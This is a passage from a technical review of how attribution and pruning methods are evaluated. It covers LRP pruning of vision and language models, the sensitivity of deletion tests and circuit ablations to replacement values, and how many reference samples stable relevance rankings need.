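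That search gave optimised LRP an advantage over integrated gradients, which had no settings to tune. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues tuned LRP on the validation set and do not mention using other images for the final comparison. But tuning is unlikely to explain most of LRP's lead. On three of the four convolutional networks, the search chose the epsilon rule for every layer. When the researchers applied the same rule to ViT-B-16, it scored 0.83 for neurons and 0.85 for attention heads, well ahead of integrated gradients.

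For the convolutional networks, settings that give good heatmaps also work well for pruning, within 0.04 of the optimum. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues expected this, because pruning by score and measuring accuracy is much like applying a heatmap test inside the network.

The vision transformer doesn't fit that expectation. Its "faithful" setting did worse than the plain epsilon rule for both kinds of component, and for attention heads it was barely better than random. In the reverse comparison, which deleted pixels from about 1,000 ImageNet images in 100 steps, the setting that was best for pruning gave noisier heatmaps and did worse than the "faithful" one. A deletion test on pixels is therefore poor evidence that a method will rank a transformer's components well.

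The random column is the baseline for the others. ViT-B-16 keeps much of its accuracy when heads are deleted at random, so an area of 0.78 for heads is weak evidence for a method, while 0.71 on ResNet-50 is strong evidence.

The comparison between rules can also depend on how the deletion results are summarized. For neurons in ViT-B-16, the epsilon rule had a much larger area than the "faithful" setting, 0.83 against 0.75, but it was slightly behind on the share of neurons that could be removed while keeping 95% of the original accuracy, 49% against 51%. This second gap is within the 3-point margin of error, so an engineer who will never prune beyond 50% has little reason to prefer the rule with the larger area.

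### Rankings that change with the replacement value

All these pruning tests used zero as the replacement value. Tests on pixels have tried many others, and the winner often changes.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with more than 2,000 ImageNet images. They deleted the most important pixels first and varied only the replacement. The 11 replacements included black, the average colour of the dataset, random noise, shuffled pixels and versions of the image with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement, both for the ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer.

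Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, counted the disagreements. They ranked six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet images, using 40 versions of the test. The versions combined five ways of filling deleted patches, four patch sizes and two differently trained ResNet-50s. Deleting the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and deleting the least important first produced 23. Three of the methods show how far the results can diverge:

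| Filling for deleted patches | Order of deletion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches from random training images | Most important first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Patches from random training images | Least important first | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Patches painted in by a diffusion model | Most important first | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
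| Patches painted in by a diffusion model | Least important first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Saliency here means ranking by gradient size alone. Integrated gradients comes first in two versions of the test and last in the other two. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to promote a method could pick the version in which it ranks first.

### The best ranking for a linear model

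Picard and colleagues prove that the problem arises even in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Their first proposition covers deletion that sets inputs to zero, starting with those ranked most important. Each deletion lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, and an early deletion also lowers every later point on the curve. The area under the curve is therefore smallest when the inputs with the largest $w_i x_i$ are deleted first. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give this order.

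Their second proposition replaces each deleted $x_i$ with $x_i + \xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. It states that the best order now puts the largest weights $w_i$ first, as the plain gradient does. The direction is wrong. This noise has a mean of one half, so deleting an input raises the output by $w_i/2$ on average. After all $d$ inputs, the expected sum of the recorded outputs is

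$$d\,f(x) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(d-j+1)\,w_{u_j}$$

where $u_j$ is the input deleted in step $j$. The first deletion has the largest multiplier, so the sum is smallest when the most negative weight goes first. Ranking by the plain gradient gives the worst possible score. It would give the best one if the noise had a negative mean, and with a mean of zero, every order would tie on average.

The function $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 5), where the output is 8, makes this concrete. Each cell adds the outputs after one and two deletions, and lower is better:

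| What happens to a deleted input | Sum if $x_1$ goes first | Sum if $x_2$ goes first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes zero | 5 + 0 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 | $x_2$ first |
| Gains noise with mean +½ | 9.5 + 10 = 19.5 | 8.5 + 10 = 18.5 | $x_2$ first |
| Gains noise with mean −½ | 6.5 + 6 = 12.5 | 7.5 + 6 = 13.5 | $x_1$ first |
| Takes its value from (0, 4) | 5 + 4 = 9 | 7 + 4 = 11 | $x_1$ first |

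The plain gradient ranks $x_1$ first because $x_1$ has the larger weight. This order is better in the third row but worse in the second.

Picard and colleagues' main conclusion holds despite the error, because the best order still depends on how deleted inputs are treated. The last row suggests a more general result for linear models. If deletion sets input $i$ to a fixed value $r_i$, the output falls by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the input's contribution measured against the baseline $r$. The test therefore always gives the best score to the attribution whose baseline equals the replacement value. It can't show which baseline is right, because the choice of replacement value determines which baseline scores best.

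Deep networks show a weaker version of this effect. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with several methods of filling in absent patches, then tested each set of values with several methods of filling in deleted patches. Using the same method for both always gave the best or very nearly the best result. A mismatch lowered the score on their combined measure by up to 0.07. Even with the worst mismatch, Shapley values still scored 0.40 on the main test, ahead of LRP at 0.35 and integrated gradients at 0.23.

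### Why insertion looks more stable

Picard and colleagues trust their insertion results less than their deletion results, even though the replacement value changed the ranking of methods on the ResNet-50 much less under insertion.

Their reason is that insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, which is unlike anything in the training data. They measured an altered image's unfamiliarity as the distance between the network's internal activations for it and those for the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from very unfamiliar images, while 80% of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones. They conclude that insertion favours methods that quickly restore something the network recognises as a photograph. If so, the rankings agree because every version of the test measures this ability, which may have little to do with how accurate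 the explanation is.

The 80% figures are weaker evidence than they look. A deletion curve is highest at the start, when the image is almost whole, so most of the area under it has to come from images that are still familiar to the model. But all methods have nearly the same curve there, and the differences that decide the ranking may arise later, when the image is no longer familiar.

The stability also doesn't hold in every case. On the vision transformer, Picard and colleagues found that insertion depended more on the replacement value. Blücher and colleagues used a least-important-first test, which passes through the same images as insertion, and found more distinct rankings with that order than with most-important-first.

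### States the network never met in training

Unfamiliar inputs are a problem for every deletion test. A network's confidence may fall after a deletion because information was lost or because what remains is unfamiliar to the network.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, tested VGG-16 by masking pixels in the order given by GradCAM, which produces smooth heatmaps, and also in random order. Accuracy fell faster with the random order, probably because random masking covers the whole image with specks, while GradCAM's order blanks out one compact region and leaves the rest looking like a photograph. Under the usual interpretation of a deletion test, the same result would mean that the random order had found the more important pixels.

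The simplest way to keep masked images close to real ones is to stop masking early. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels, because the result becomes less representative as the image becomes less realistic. The test then covers only one end of the ranking, and even a few altered pixels can be unfamiliar to the network.

ROAR retrains the network on masked images so that they resemble its training data. Gevaert and colleagues reject this procedure for their purpose. A retrained network can learn to use whatever information remains, so the test measures which pixels are informative in the data rather than which ones the original network used. The shape of the masked region can also reveal the class, for example when a method masks exactly the outline of a bird and the retrained network recognises that outline.

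Another response is to fill the gap with realistic content. Blücher and colleagues deleted random patches and measured how well the network still recognised the original class. Recognition declined least when a diffusion model filled in the missing patches. The results also closely matched those from a vision transformer that can skip patches, which makes diffusion infilling a plausible substitute for actually removing them. Patches from other training images did badly, even though they are natural, because they don't fit the rest of the picture.

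How unfamiliar a patch is to a network depends on the network's training as well as on the image. In the same experiments, one ResNet-50 lost confidence quickly when patches were replaced with the dataset's average colour. Another ResNet-50, trained with a newer procedure, remained confident with much of the image covered. Its training had included heavily altered images, so it had probably learned to ignore blank patches.

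Picard and colleagues object that realistic filling can put the deleted information back. Their example is a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good attribution method ranks the snow first, the test deletes it, and the diffusion model fills the gap with more snow, based on the rest of the picture. The prediction doesn't change, so a correct explanation gets a bad score.

These responses matter less for pruning. An engineer will use the pruned network, so a loss of accuracy counts whether it comes from missing information or from unfamiliar activations. The objection matters more when a researcher takes the loss as evidence that a component carries out a particular task.

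### Two proposed remedies

Blücher and colleagues propose combining the two orders of deletion. Let $M$ be the area when the most important patches go first, $L$ the area when the least important go first, and $R$ the area for a random order. The improvements over random are $R - M$ and $L - R$. If deletion is so destructive that $R$ is only 0.1, no method can improve on random by more than 0.1 in the first order, so differences between methods barely show. The second order then has plenty of room. When $R$ is close to 1, the situation reverses. Adding the two improvements cancels $R$:

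$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

Across 40 versions of the deletion test, symmetric relevance gain (SRG) reduced the number of different rankings to 7, and those 7 differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

Picard and colleagues dispute that this solves the problem. They computed the same measure for 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement values and found that it was as unstable as deletion and insertion. In their view, the earlier test looked stable because it lacked replacement values that remove a lot of information.

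In the linear example, with zero as the replacement value, ranking $x_2$ first gives an SRG of 5 − 3 = 2, and ranking $x_1$ first gives −2. With (0, 4) as the replacement, the two values swap. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels the random baseline, so SRG is useful for reducing the effect of how destructive the test is. But both curves still depend on what replaces the deleted inputs, so tests with different replacements can disagree about which ranking is better.

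Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without producing unfamiliar images, but found that the standard options that do better on one of these goals do worse on the other. The network often assigns a class with high confidence even to an image made only of replacement values, so these images aren't neutral inputs. They instead search for an image that sets all the inputs to the network's last layer to zero, while keeping the strength of each frequency equal to its average over natural images. The output then depends only on the last layer's biases.

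This image offered a better trade-off than the other options, and it can't leak information about the picture under test because it is the same for every picture. But each network needs its own image, and the search isn't guaranteed to find the best one. Using it would also produce agreement mainly because everyone would follow the same convention. A lower unfamiliarity score doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

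### From pixels to components

Researchers testing a circuit usually remove everything outside it and measure how well the model still does the task. This is a single point on a least-important-first curve. They call the removal ablation, and they have several replacement values to choose from:

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Nothing |
| Noise | The activation after adding noise to the input's word vectors | A degraded version of the original information |
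| Mean | The average activation over a set of prompts | Whatever is the same for all those prompts |
| Resample | The activation from another prompt, usually a corrupted one | What the two prompts share, plus details of the other prompt |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested how much this choice matters, mainly on a well-known GPT-2 circuit for completing a sentence with the recipient's name. The measure is how much higher the ablated model scores the correct name than the other name in the prompt, as a percentage of the same gap in the full model. The researchers who found the circuit had reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole components at selected word positions.

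Resample ablation of components gave systematically lower results than mean ablation. Ablating edges instead of whole components gave much higher results, with a median well above 100% when the test distinguished word positions. Ablating at every position lowered the results. Miller and colleagues argue that the original researchers might have settled on a different circuit if they had used a different test.

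Data choices affected the result in two further ways. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations that served as replacement values. It also depended on whether averaging came before or after taking percentages. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 100%, but the average of the ratios, 75% and 200%, is 137.5%. The percentages for individual prompts varied enormously, with some outliers in the tens of thousands.

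A replacement value can also add information. In another task, a model had to choose a famous athlete's sport from three options. Mean-ablating the entire model left accuracy at about 33%, which is chance. Resample ablation brought it to 0%, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer.

To find out which result is correct, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from known programs instead of trained. One of these models computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it in place. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this model because they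 used or approximated resample ablation, while the answer key assumed zero ablation. When the answer key matched the ablation and every method scored edges, all three found the correct circuit.

Each circuit is correct for its own question. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". For the name-completion circuit, they recommend zero ablation if the task is meant to include deciding that a name comes next, and mean ablation if not.

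Later work confirms that the choice of replacement value can decide a result. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested its circuits with resample ablation and then checked some with mean ablation. On a task about completing Python documentation, accuracy under mean ablation fell to 0.00 for the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. Circuits that withstood the change generally kept most of the network, which suggests that the replacement value matters more as more edges are removed.

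The choice of ablation can also change how circuits compare. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the kind of input they came from. Under resample ablation, they had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model. The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. The zero-ablation result means little for models with at least 410 million parameters, because their accuracy was at most 0.02, which left almost no room for a difference. The mean-ablation result is more informative, though the test could have missed a small effect.

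Zero ablation is often the most disruptive option. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to maintain performance. The paper attributes this to the shared stream of activations that all of a transformer's components write to, which means that zeroing a component irrelevant to the task can disturb later components that are relevant. Mean ablation preserves what the component usually writes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports the objection that an average activation can also be unfamiliar to the model, but still uses mean ablation because it gave much more complete circuits than activation patching.

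Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that does the least damage. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), they replace a component's activation with

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{loss with the activation fixed at } a\bigr]$$

Replacing a component's output with the best single value gives an average loss at least as low as any other replacement that ignores the input, because the average over many possible values can't be lower than the result for the best one. Any loss beyond that under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from misleading the later layers, an effect called spoofing.

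This gives a principled minimum for the damage, but it doesn't measure everything a component does. If a component always writes the same vector, the best constant is at least as good as that vector, so removing the component appears to do no damage even when the model couldn't work without it. The constant also has to come from data, so the choice of samples matters again.

Some rankings work about equally well whichever replacement value is used. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup attention heads, which take over when other heads are missing. Ablating one head at a time identified them poorly, scoring from 0.603 under zero ablation to 0.753 under mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking that accounts for what happens when other heads are already missing scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under zero, mean, resample and noise ablation. A measure suited to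 the question may therefore depend less on the replacement value, although this result covers only one task in GPT-2 small.

The dependence found for pixels thus carries over to circuits. For pruning, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues removed components only by setting them to zero, so there is no direct comparison with other replacement values. Mean replacement would be a realistic alternative. When a neuron feeds a linear layer, an engineer can delete it and add its average contribution to the next layer's bias, which adds no computation when the network runs. A neuron whose activation is always 10 can have a high relevance under LRP, and setting it to zero can do great damage, but removing it this way leaves the network's output unchanged.

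## How many reference samples a stable score needs

Every deletion test starts from a ranking of components, and a ranking based on a limited number of reference samples depends partly on which samples were drawn. A second set of samples from the same population would put some components in a different order. Using more samples makes these changes rarer, but the number needed depends on which components a researcher needs to tell apart.

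### The chance of ordering two components wrongly

Suppose component $j$ has a higher mean relevance than component $k$ over the whole population. On each input, subtract $k$'s relevance from $j$'s. Let $d$ be the mean of these differences and $s$ their standard deviation. The average difference over $n$ independent samples still has mean $d$, but its standard deviation is only $s/\sqrt{n}$. The reference set orders the pair wrongly if this average comes out below zero. Averages of many independent samples are roughly normally distributed, so

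$$P(\text{wrong order}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $s = 1$, the probabilities are:

| Samples | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 38% | 6% |
| 100 | 46% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 38% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Reducing the chance of an error to 5% takes about $2.71\,s^2/d^2$ samples. With $s = 1$, that is 271 samples for a gap of $d = 0.1$ and 27,100 for a gap of $d = 0.01$.

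This is why filters with nearly equal scores keep swapping ranks while the highest and lowest filters settle. ResNet-18 has 4,800 filters. If their true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbours would differ by about 0.0002, and with $s = 1$, ordering two neighbours correctly 95% of the time would take about 62 million samples. The top and bottom filters would differ by almost 1, so a handful of samples would be enough to separate them.

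Mistakes about near-ties also have little effect. The expected loss of relevance from misordering a pair is the gap between their scores times the probability of a mistake. This product never exceeds about $0.17\,s/\sqrt{n}$, because mistakes are rare when the gap is large and lose little relevance when it is small. The accuracy of a pruned network can therefore stabilize long before the ranking does.

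*The Attribution Impossibility* by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gives the same formula, with retrained models in place of samples. It also compares the mean with the median, which needs about 57% more draws to reach the same precision when scores are normally distributed.

The formula can mislead when the reference set is small. If a component matters on only 1% of inputs, about 90% of random sets of ten will contain none of those inputs, and the component will score zero. The average over ten samples is then far from normally distributed.

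Taking the absolute value of the mean adds a bias. Suppose a component has a relevance of 4 on half of all inputs and −4 on the other half. Its true mean is 0, but in random sets of ten inputs, the absolute value of its mean averages about 1. The component would look as important as one that contributes 1 on every input. With sets of 1,000 inputs, this average falls to about 0.1.

### One to two hundred samples in toy networks

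Yeom and colleagues varied the number of reference samples, using networks small enough that they could repeat each test 50 times. They generated three datasets of points in a plane: two half-moons, two circles and a set with four classes. Each network had three hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons, and they trained it on 1,000 points per class.

They scored the 3,000 hidden neurons using 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 new points per class, then removed the 1,000 neurons with the lowest scores. They compared LRP, using the positive-only rule, with gradient size, the Taylor criterion and weight size. The Taylor criterion uses gradients to estimate how much the prediction error would change if a neuron were removed. Weight size needs no samples.

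The table gives accuracy in per cent on the training points, which indicates how much of the learned decision boundary survived.

| Criterion | Samples per class | Moons | Circles | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | 99.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Weight size | none | 99.6 | 97.1 | 91.0 |
| LRP | 1 | 85.0 | 70.2 | 63.0 |
| LRP | 5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 91.9 |
| LRP | 100 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 91.3 |
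| Taylor | 1 | 79.8 | 68.4 | 34.3 |
| Taylor | 5 | 84.7 | 87.2 | 77.3 |
| Taylor | 100 | 94.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 |
| Gradient | 1 | 83.1 | 69.2 | 34.3 |
| Gradient | 5 | 86.1 | 82.2 | 68.0 |
| Gradient | 100 | 93.5 | 90.9 | 82.7 |

With one sample per class, weight size performs much better than the other criteria. With five, LRP performs best, though by less than one percentage point on two of the three datasets. The Taylor and gradient criteria keep improving with more samples but still do worse than LRP at 200 per class. On new points with heavy noise added, LRP performs best on two datasets and weight size performs best on the moons dataset.

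Yeom and colleagues also measured how closely the rankings from different sample sets agreed. With ten samples per class, they compared all 1,225 pairs of the 50 repetitions. Overlap is the share of neurons that two groups of 250 have in common, which would be about 0.08 by chance. The ranges cover the three datasets.

| Measure of agreement | LRP | Gradient | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the 250 neurons kept longest | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64–0.76 | 0.46–0.51 |
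| Overlap of the 250 neurons removed first | 0.79–0.95 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.83–0.92 |
| Rank correlation over all neurons | 0.14–0.16 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.07–0.08 |

LRP's advantage is limited to the neurons kept longest. For the neurons removed first, it was slightly more consistent than the other two on the moons dataset and slightly less consistent on the other datasets. This probably explains the accuracy results. The Taylor criterion reliably identifies neurons to remove, but which neurons it keeps depends heavily on the sample.

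The rank correlation of about 0.15 is too low to fit the overlaps. If two rankings of 3,000 neurons agreed on the top 250 and the bottom 250 and were otherwise random, their rank correlation would be about 0.42. LRP's overlaps imply a correlation of at least 0.35 or so. The published figure may come from a different calculation, so it is weak evidence of how much the middle of the ranking moves. Yeom and colleagues interpret it as minor local reordering, though at face value it would strongly suggest that the middle is almost random.

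Pruning criteria that give similar accuracy can also rank neurons differently. The overlap between the 250 neurons that LRP kept longest and the 250 that weight size kept longest was 0.08 on the moons and 0.09 on the circles, which is what chance would produce. Yet both criteria left networks that worked well. Many different subsets of neurons can keep a network accurate, so high accuracy after pruning doesn't identify one set as the important one.

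### Are ten samples enough?

Yeom and colleagues conclude that five to ten samples per class suffice for these networks. Part of their evidence is a comparison of LRP rankings from ten samples per class with rankings from other numbers. The figures are overlaps for the 250 neurons kept longest:

| Compared with | Moons | Circles | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per class | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
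| 2 per class | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 5 per class | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 10 per class | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 200 per class | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The levelling-off is weaker evidence than it looks, because every comparison includes a ranking based on only ten samples per class, and errors in that ranking limit the agreement however good the other ranking is. Comparing two independent sets of 200 would show whether the ranking continues to settle after ten. Still, an overlap of 0.93 to 0.95 with the larger set means that ten samples per class are enough to find most of the right neurons.

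For the neurons removed first, the same comparison on the four-class data falls slightly, from 0.79 to 0.76 (last column), which is more puzzling. Yeom and colleagues blame the variability of the ten-sample sets, but random error alone should make those sets agree better with a large set than with each other, so the small sets must share a bias. Neurons that respond only in a small region of the plane could cause it, since ten points per class would often miss that region.

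Yeom and colleagues used ten images per class to prune larger image classifiers without retraining them, and didn't vary that number. When they used LRP to prune ImageNet networks for classifying cats and dogs, accuracy stayed close to 100% on average. But in 2 of 20 repetitions on VGG-16, accuracy changed abruptly when about half the filters were gone, then recovered. They investigated but found no explanation. An average over repetitions can hide this kind of failure, which matters because an engineer normally prunes only once.

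### Why LRP might vary less between samples

Yeom and colleagues attribute LRP's stability to continuity, meaning that a small change in the input changes the scores only a little. Gradients in ReLU networks aren't continuous, because a neuron's gradient jumps when the neuron switches on or off.

An example is a piece of network that outputs the larger of two positive activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Three ReLU neurons are enough to build it:

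$$\max(a_1, a_2) = \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2) + \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2 - a_1) + \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2)$$

Moving from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) hardly changes the input and leaves the output at 1.01:

| Activations | Gradient times activation | LRP, positive-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1) | 1.01 and 0 | 0.51 and 0.50 |
| (1, 1.01) | 0 and 1.01 | 0.50 and 0.51 |

The gradient-based score moves all the credit from one component to the other, while the LRP scores change by 0.01. Jumps like this increase $s$ in the misordering formula, so the ranking needs more samples.

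The argument is plausible, but the toy experiments don't isolate the effect of continuity. Even a continuous score can differ greatly between independent samples, because they usually lie far apart. The Taylor criterion also differs from LRP in explaining the prediction error rather than the output. A network that classifies most points confidently has almost no error on them, so a few points near the decision boundary may determine the whole Taylor average. That would make the ranking unstable even if the score had no jumps.

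The continuity argument also depends on the LRP rule. In a ReLU network without biases, the epsilon rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, so its scores jump in the example as the gradient does. Continuity therefore can't explain good results with few samples under the epsilon rule, which the later experiments used.

### Ten images or eight thousand passages

In 2024, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues repeated the check on ResNet-18, using the epsilon rule in every layer and 20 random seeds. They could prune less with fewer than ten images per class, but using more than ten brought no improvement. For the vision transformer ViT-B-16, the number of images had no visible effect on pruning, whether they removed attention heads or neurons.

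The result for attention heads is not very informative, since removing heads at random works almost as well. For neurons, however, the epsilon rule did much better than random removal, so even small reference sets must have carried information about which neurons mattered. But these tests measured the accuracy of the pruned network, not the overlap between rankings, and the toy networks show that accuracy can stay the same while the choice of neurons changes.

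Language models gave a different result. In their 2025 experiments, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues removed half the weights of TinyLlama, a model with about 1.1 billion parameters, using reference sets of different sizes. With LRP, performance was unstable for small sets and improved steadily as the sets grew. Wanda needed far fewer passages. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better:

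| Pruning method | Passages of 2,048 tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | 7.98 |
| Weight size | none | 24.42 |
| Wanda | 128 | 11.52 |
| LRP | 128 | 11.85 |
| LRP | 8,192 | 11.35 |

LRP with 8,192 passages does better than Wanda with 128, though the comparison isn't quite even because memory limits kept Wanda to at most 1,024 passages. LRP takes about five seconds per passage on TinyLlama, so 128 passages take about 11 minutes and 8,192 take more than 11 hours. Using 64 times as many passages removed only about 13% of the perplexity that pruning had added.

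Agreement between repeated draws doesn't show that the ranking has settled, so a researcher also has to test a larger set. At 128 passages, the standard error of perplexity over three separate draws was only 0.01, but the larger set lowered perplexity by 0.5. With so many weights, each draw probably makes a similar number of mistakes about different weights, so the total damage is almost the same each time.

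### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The experiments on image classifiers and on TinyLlama differ in several ways at once:

| | ResNet-18 | ViT-B-16 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they removed | Filters | Neurons or attention heads | Single weights |
| Components ranked together | 4,800 | 46,080 neurons or 144 heads | The weights feeding one neuron |
| Reference samples | Images of three classes | Images of three classes | General web text |
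| Measure | Accuracy | Accuracy | Perplexity |
| Effect of more samples | None beyond ten per class | None visible | Steady improvement |

The propagation rule is an unlikely cause, because all three experiments used the epsilon rule. Neither paper tests the remaining differences separately, so the explanations below are conjecture.

Ranking whole filters probably takes fewer reference samples than ranking single weights, because a filter's relevance combines the contributions of many weights and some of the variation between samples cancels in the sum. A filter that spans 3 × 3 positions and 64 input channels has 576 weights. If two such filters differed by the same small gap in every weight, with independent noise, the total gap would be 576 times as large as the gap for one weight, but its standard deviation would be only 24 times as large. Ranking the two filters would then take 576 times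 fewer samples than ranking two weights. Real noise is correlated, so the saving would be smaller.

Thirty images can represent three classes fairly well, but 128 passages can't cover everything people write about. If a weight matters only for a subject that appears in one passage in a thousand, 88% of 128-passage sets will contain no example of it, compared with 0.03% of 8,192-passage sets. The toy networks' inputs were the easiest to cover because they were points in a plane.

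The number of components seems to be a weak explanation for how sensitive a model's scores are to the number of samples. More components mean smaller gaps between neighbouring scores, but ViT-B-16 was less sensitive than ResNet-18, even though it has almost ten times as many neurons as ResNet-18 has filters. In TinyLlama, each weight was compared only with the few thousand others that feed the same neuron.

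None of these three differences can be the whole explanation, because Wanda scored the same weights on the same kind of text and needed few passages. Wanda adds up squared activations, which can't cancel. LRP scores can be positive or negative, so a weight's relevance on one passage can offset its relevance on another, leaving a small mean and a large spread. Consistent with this, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues found that LRP scores varied more than Wanda's between individual passages.

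The disagreement may also be smaller than it appears. The fall in perplexity from 11.85 to 11.35 means the model gave the correct next token a probability about 4% higher, in relative terms. A change that small might not be visible in the accuracy of a three-class image classifier.

A direct test would be to score whole neurons in TinyLlama with LRP, using reference sets of several sizes, and then repeat the test on a narrow kind of text. If whole neurons needed far fewer passages than single weights for a stable score, the number needed would depend largely on the type of component.

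Until then, neither "ten per class" nor "128 passages" is a safe general rule. A researcher can instead choose the smallest gap between components that matters, estimate $s$ from a pilot set, and calculate $n$. If that gap is 0.2 and $s$ is 1.5, a 5% chance of error requires about 152 samples. Estimating the gap from the pilot as well would be risky, because with 50 pilot samples the estimate would have a standard error of 0.21, about as large as the gap.

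### What more samples cannot fix

So far the network has stayed the same and only the reference samples have changed. Training the same architecture with a different random seed produces a different network, and the gap between two scores may change with it. Adding reference samples makes the estimate of each network's gap more precise, but it doesn't reduce how much the gap varies between networks.

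Let $d$ now be the average gap over all retrained networks, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the gap between networks. If both sources of variation are independent and normal, the chance that one network and one reference set give the wrong order is

$$P(\text{wrong order}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2/n}}\right)$$

With $d = 0.1$, $s = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the result is:

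| Reference samples | One fixed network | Network retrained each time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 38% |
| 100 | 16% | 24% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 16% |

Caraker and colleagues study this problem for input features, mostly in models made of decision trees. When two features are correlated, the one the first tree happens to use tends to get most of the credit for the information they share, so retraining can reverse their ranking. They report this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

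Their main theorem shows that a feature ranking can't be faithful, stable and complete at once if retrained models disagree about the order of two features. A ranking is faithful to a model if it follows that model's scores, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair. Suppose one model scores feature A above feature B and another does the opposite. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, so it must be unfaithful to one of the models. The proof is short and correct, but how much the result matters depends on how often retrained models really disagree.

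They also tested remedies on artificial data with ten features in correlated groups of five. Scores from a single model ordered pairs inconsistently 16–19% of the time. Resampling the data used to compute the scores did not change this rate, while averaging the scores of 25 retrained models reduced it to 3–4%. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, but 3–4% is higher than the rate of below 1% given for 25 models in the paper's executive summary.

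Averaging helps rank two features only when there is a real gap between them. For two exactly interchangeable features, $d$ is zero, and the chance of either order is one half however many models a researcher averages. The improvement in the experiment must therefore come from pairs with real differences. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting interchangeable features as tied, but averages from a finite set of models will rarely be exactly equal, so researchers have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

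### From variance to changes in rank

Two further steps in Caraker and colleagues' argument don't hold. The first is the claim that rankings for individual inputs are, on average, at least as unstable across retrained models as global rankings. They show correctly that averaging over inputs can't increase the variance between models, but they also assume that it leaves the gap between two features unchanged. This assumption fails when different features matter on different inputs.

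Suppose feature A leads feature B by 2.1 on one input and trails it by 1.9 on another. On each input, retraining changes the gap with an independent standard deviation of 0.5:

| Ranking | Average gap | Standard deviation between models | Chance that a retrained model reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 2.1 | 0.5 | under 0.01% |
| Second input | −1.9 | 0.5 | under 0.01% |
| Mean of both | 0.1 | 0.35 | 39% |

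Averaging reduced the variation, but it reduced the gap far more, so the global ranking is close to random even though the ranking for each input is almost perfectly stable. The same can happen when scores for network components are averaged over reference samples. If two components are nearly tied overall because each matters for a different class, separate scores for each class would be more useful than a larger set of mixed samples.

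The second problem is the threshold Caraker and colleagues propose for judging whether an order is reliable. They divide the average gap over $M$ retrained models by its standard error and treat the order as reliable if the result is at least 1.96. They conclude that a retrained model then reverses the order at most about 2.5% of the time, but that figure applies to the ranking based on the average of all $M$ models. By their own formula, the chance that a single retrained model reverses the order is $\Phi(-1.96/\sqrt{M})$ at the threshold, which is 35% for 25 models.

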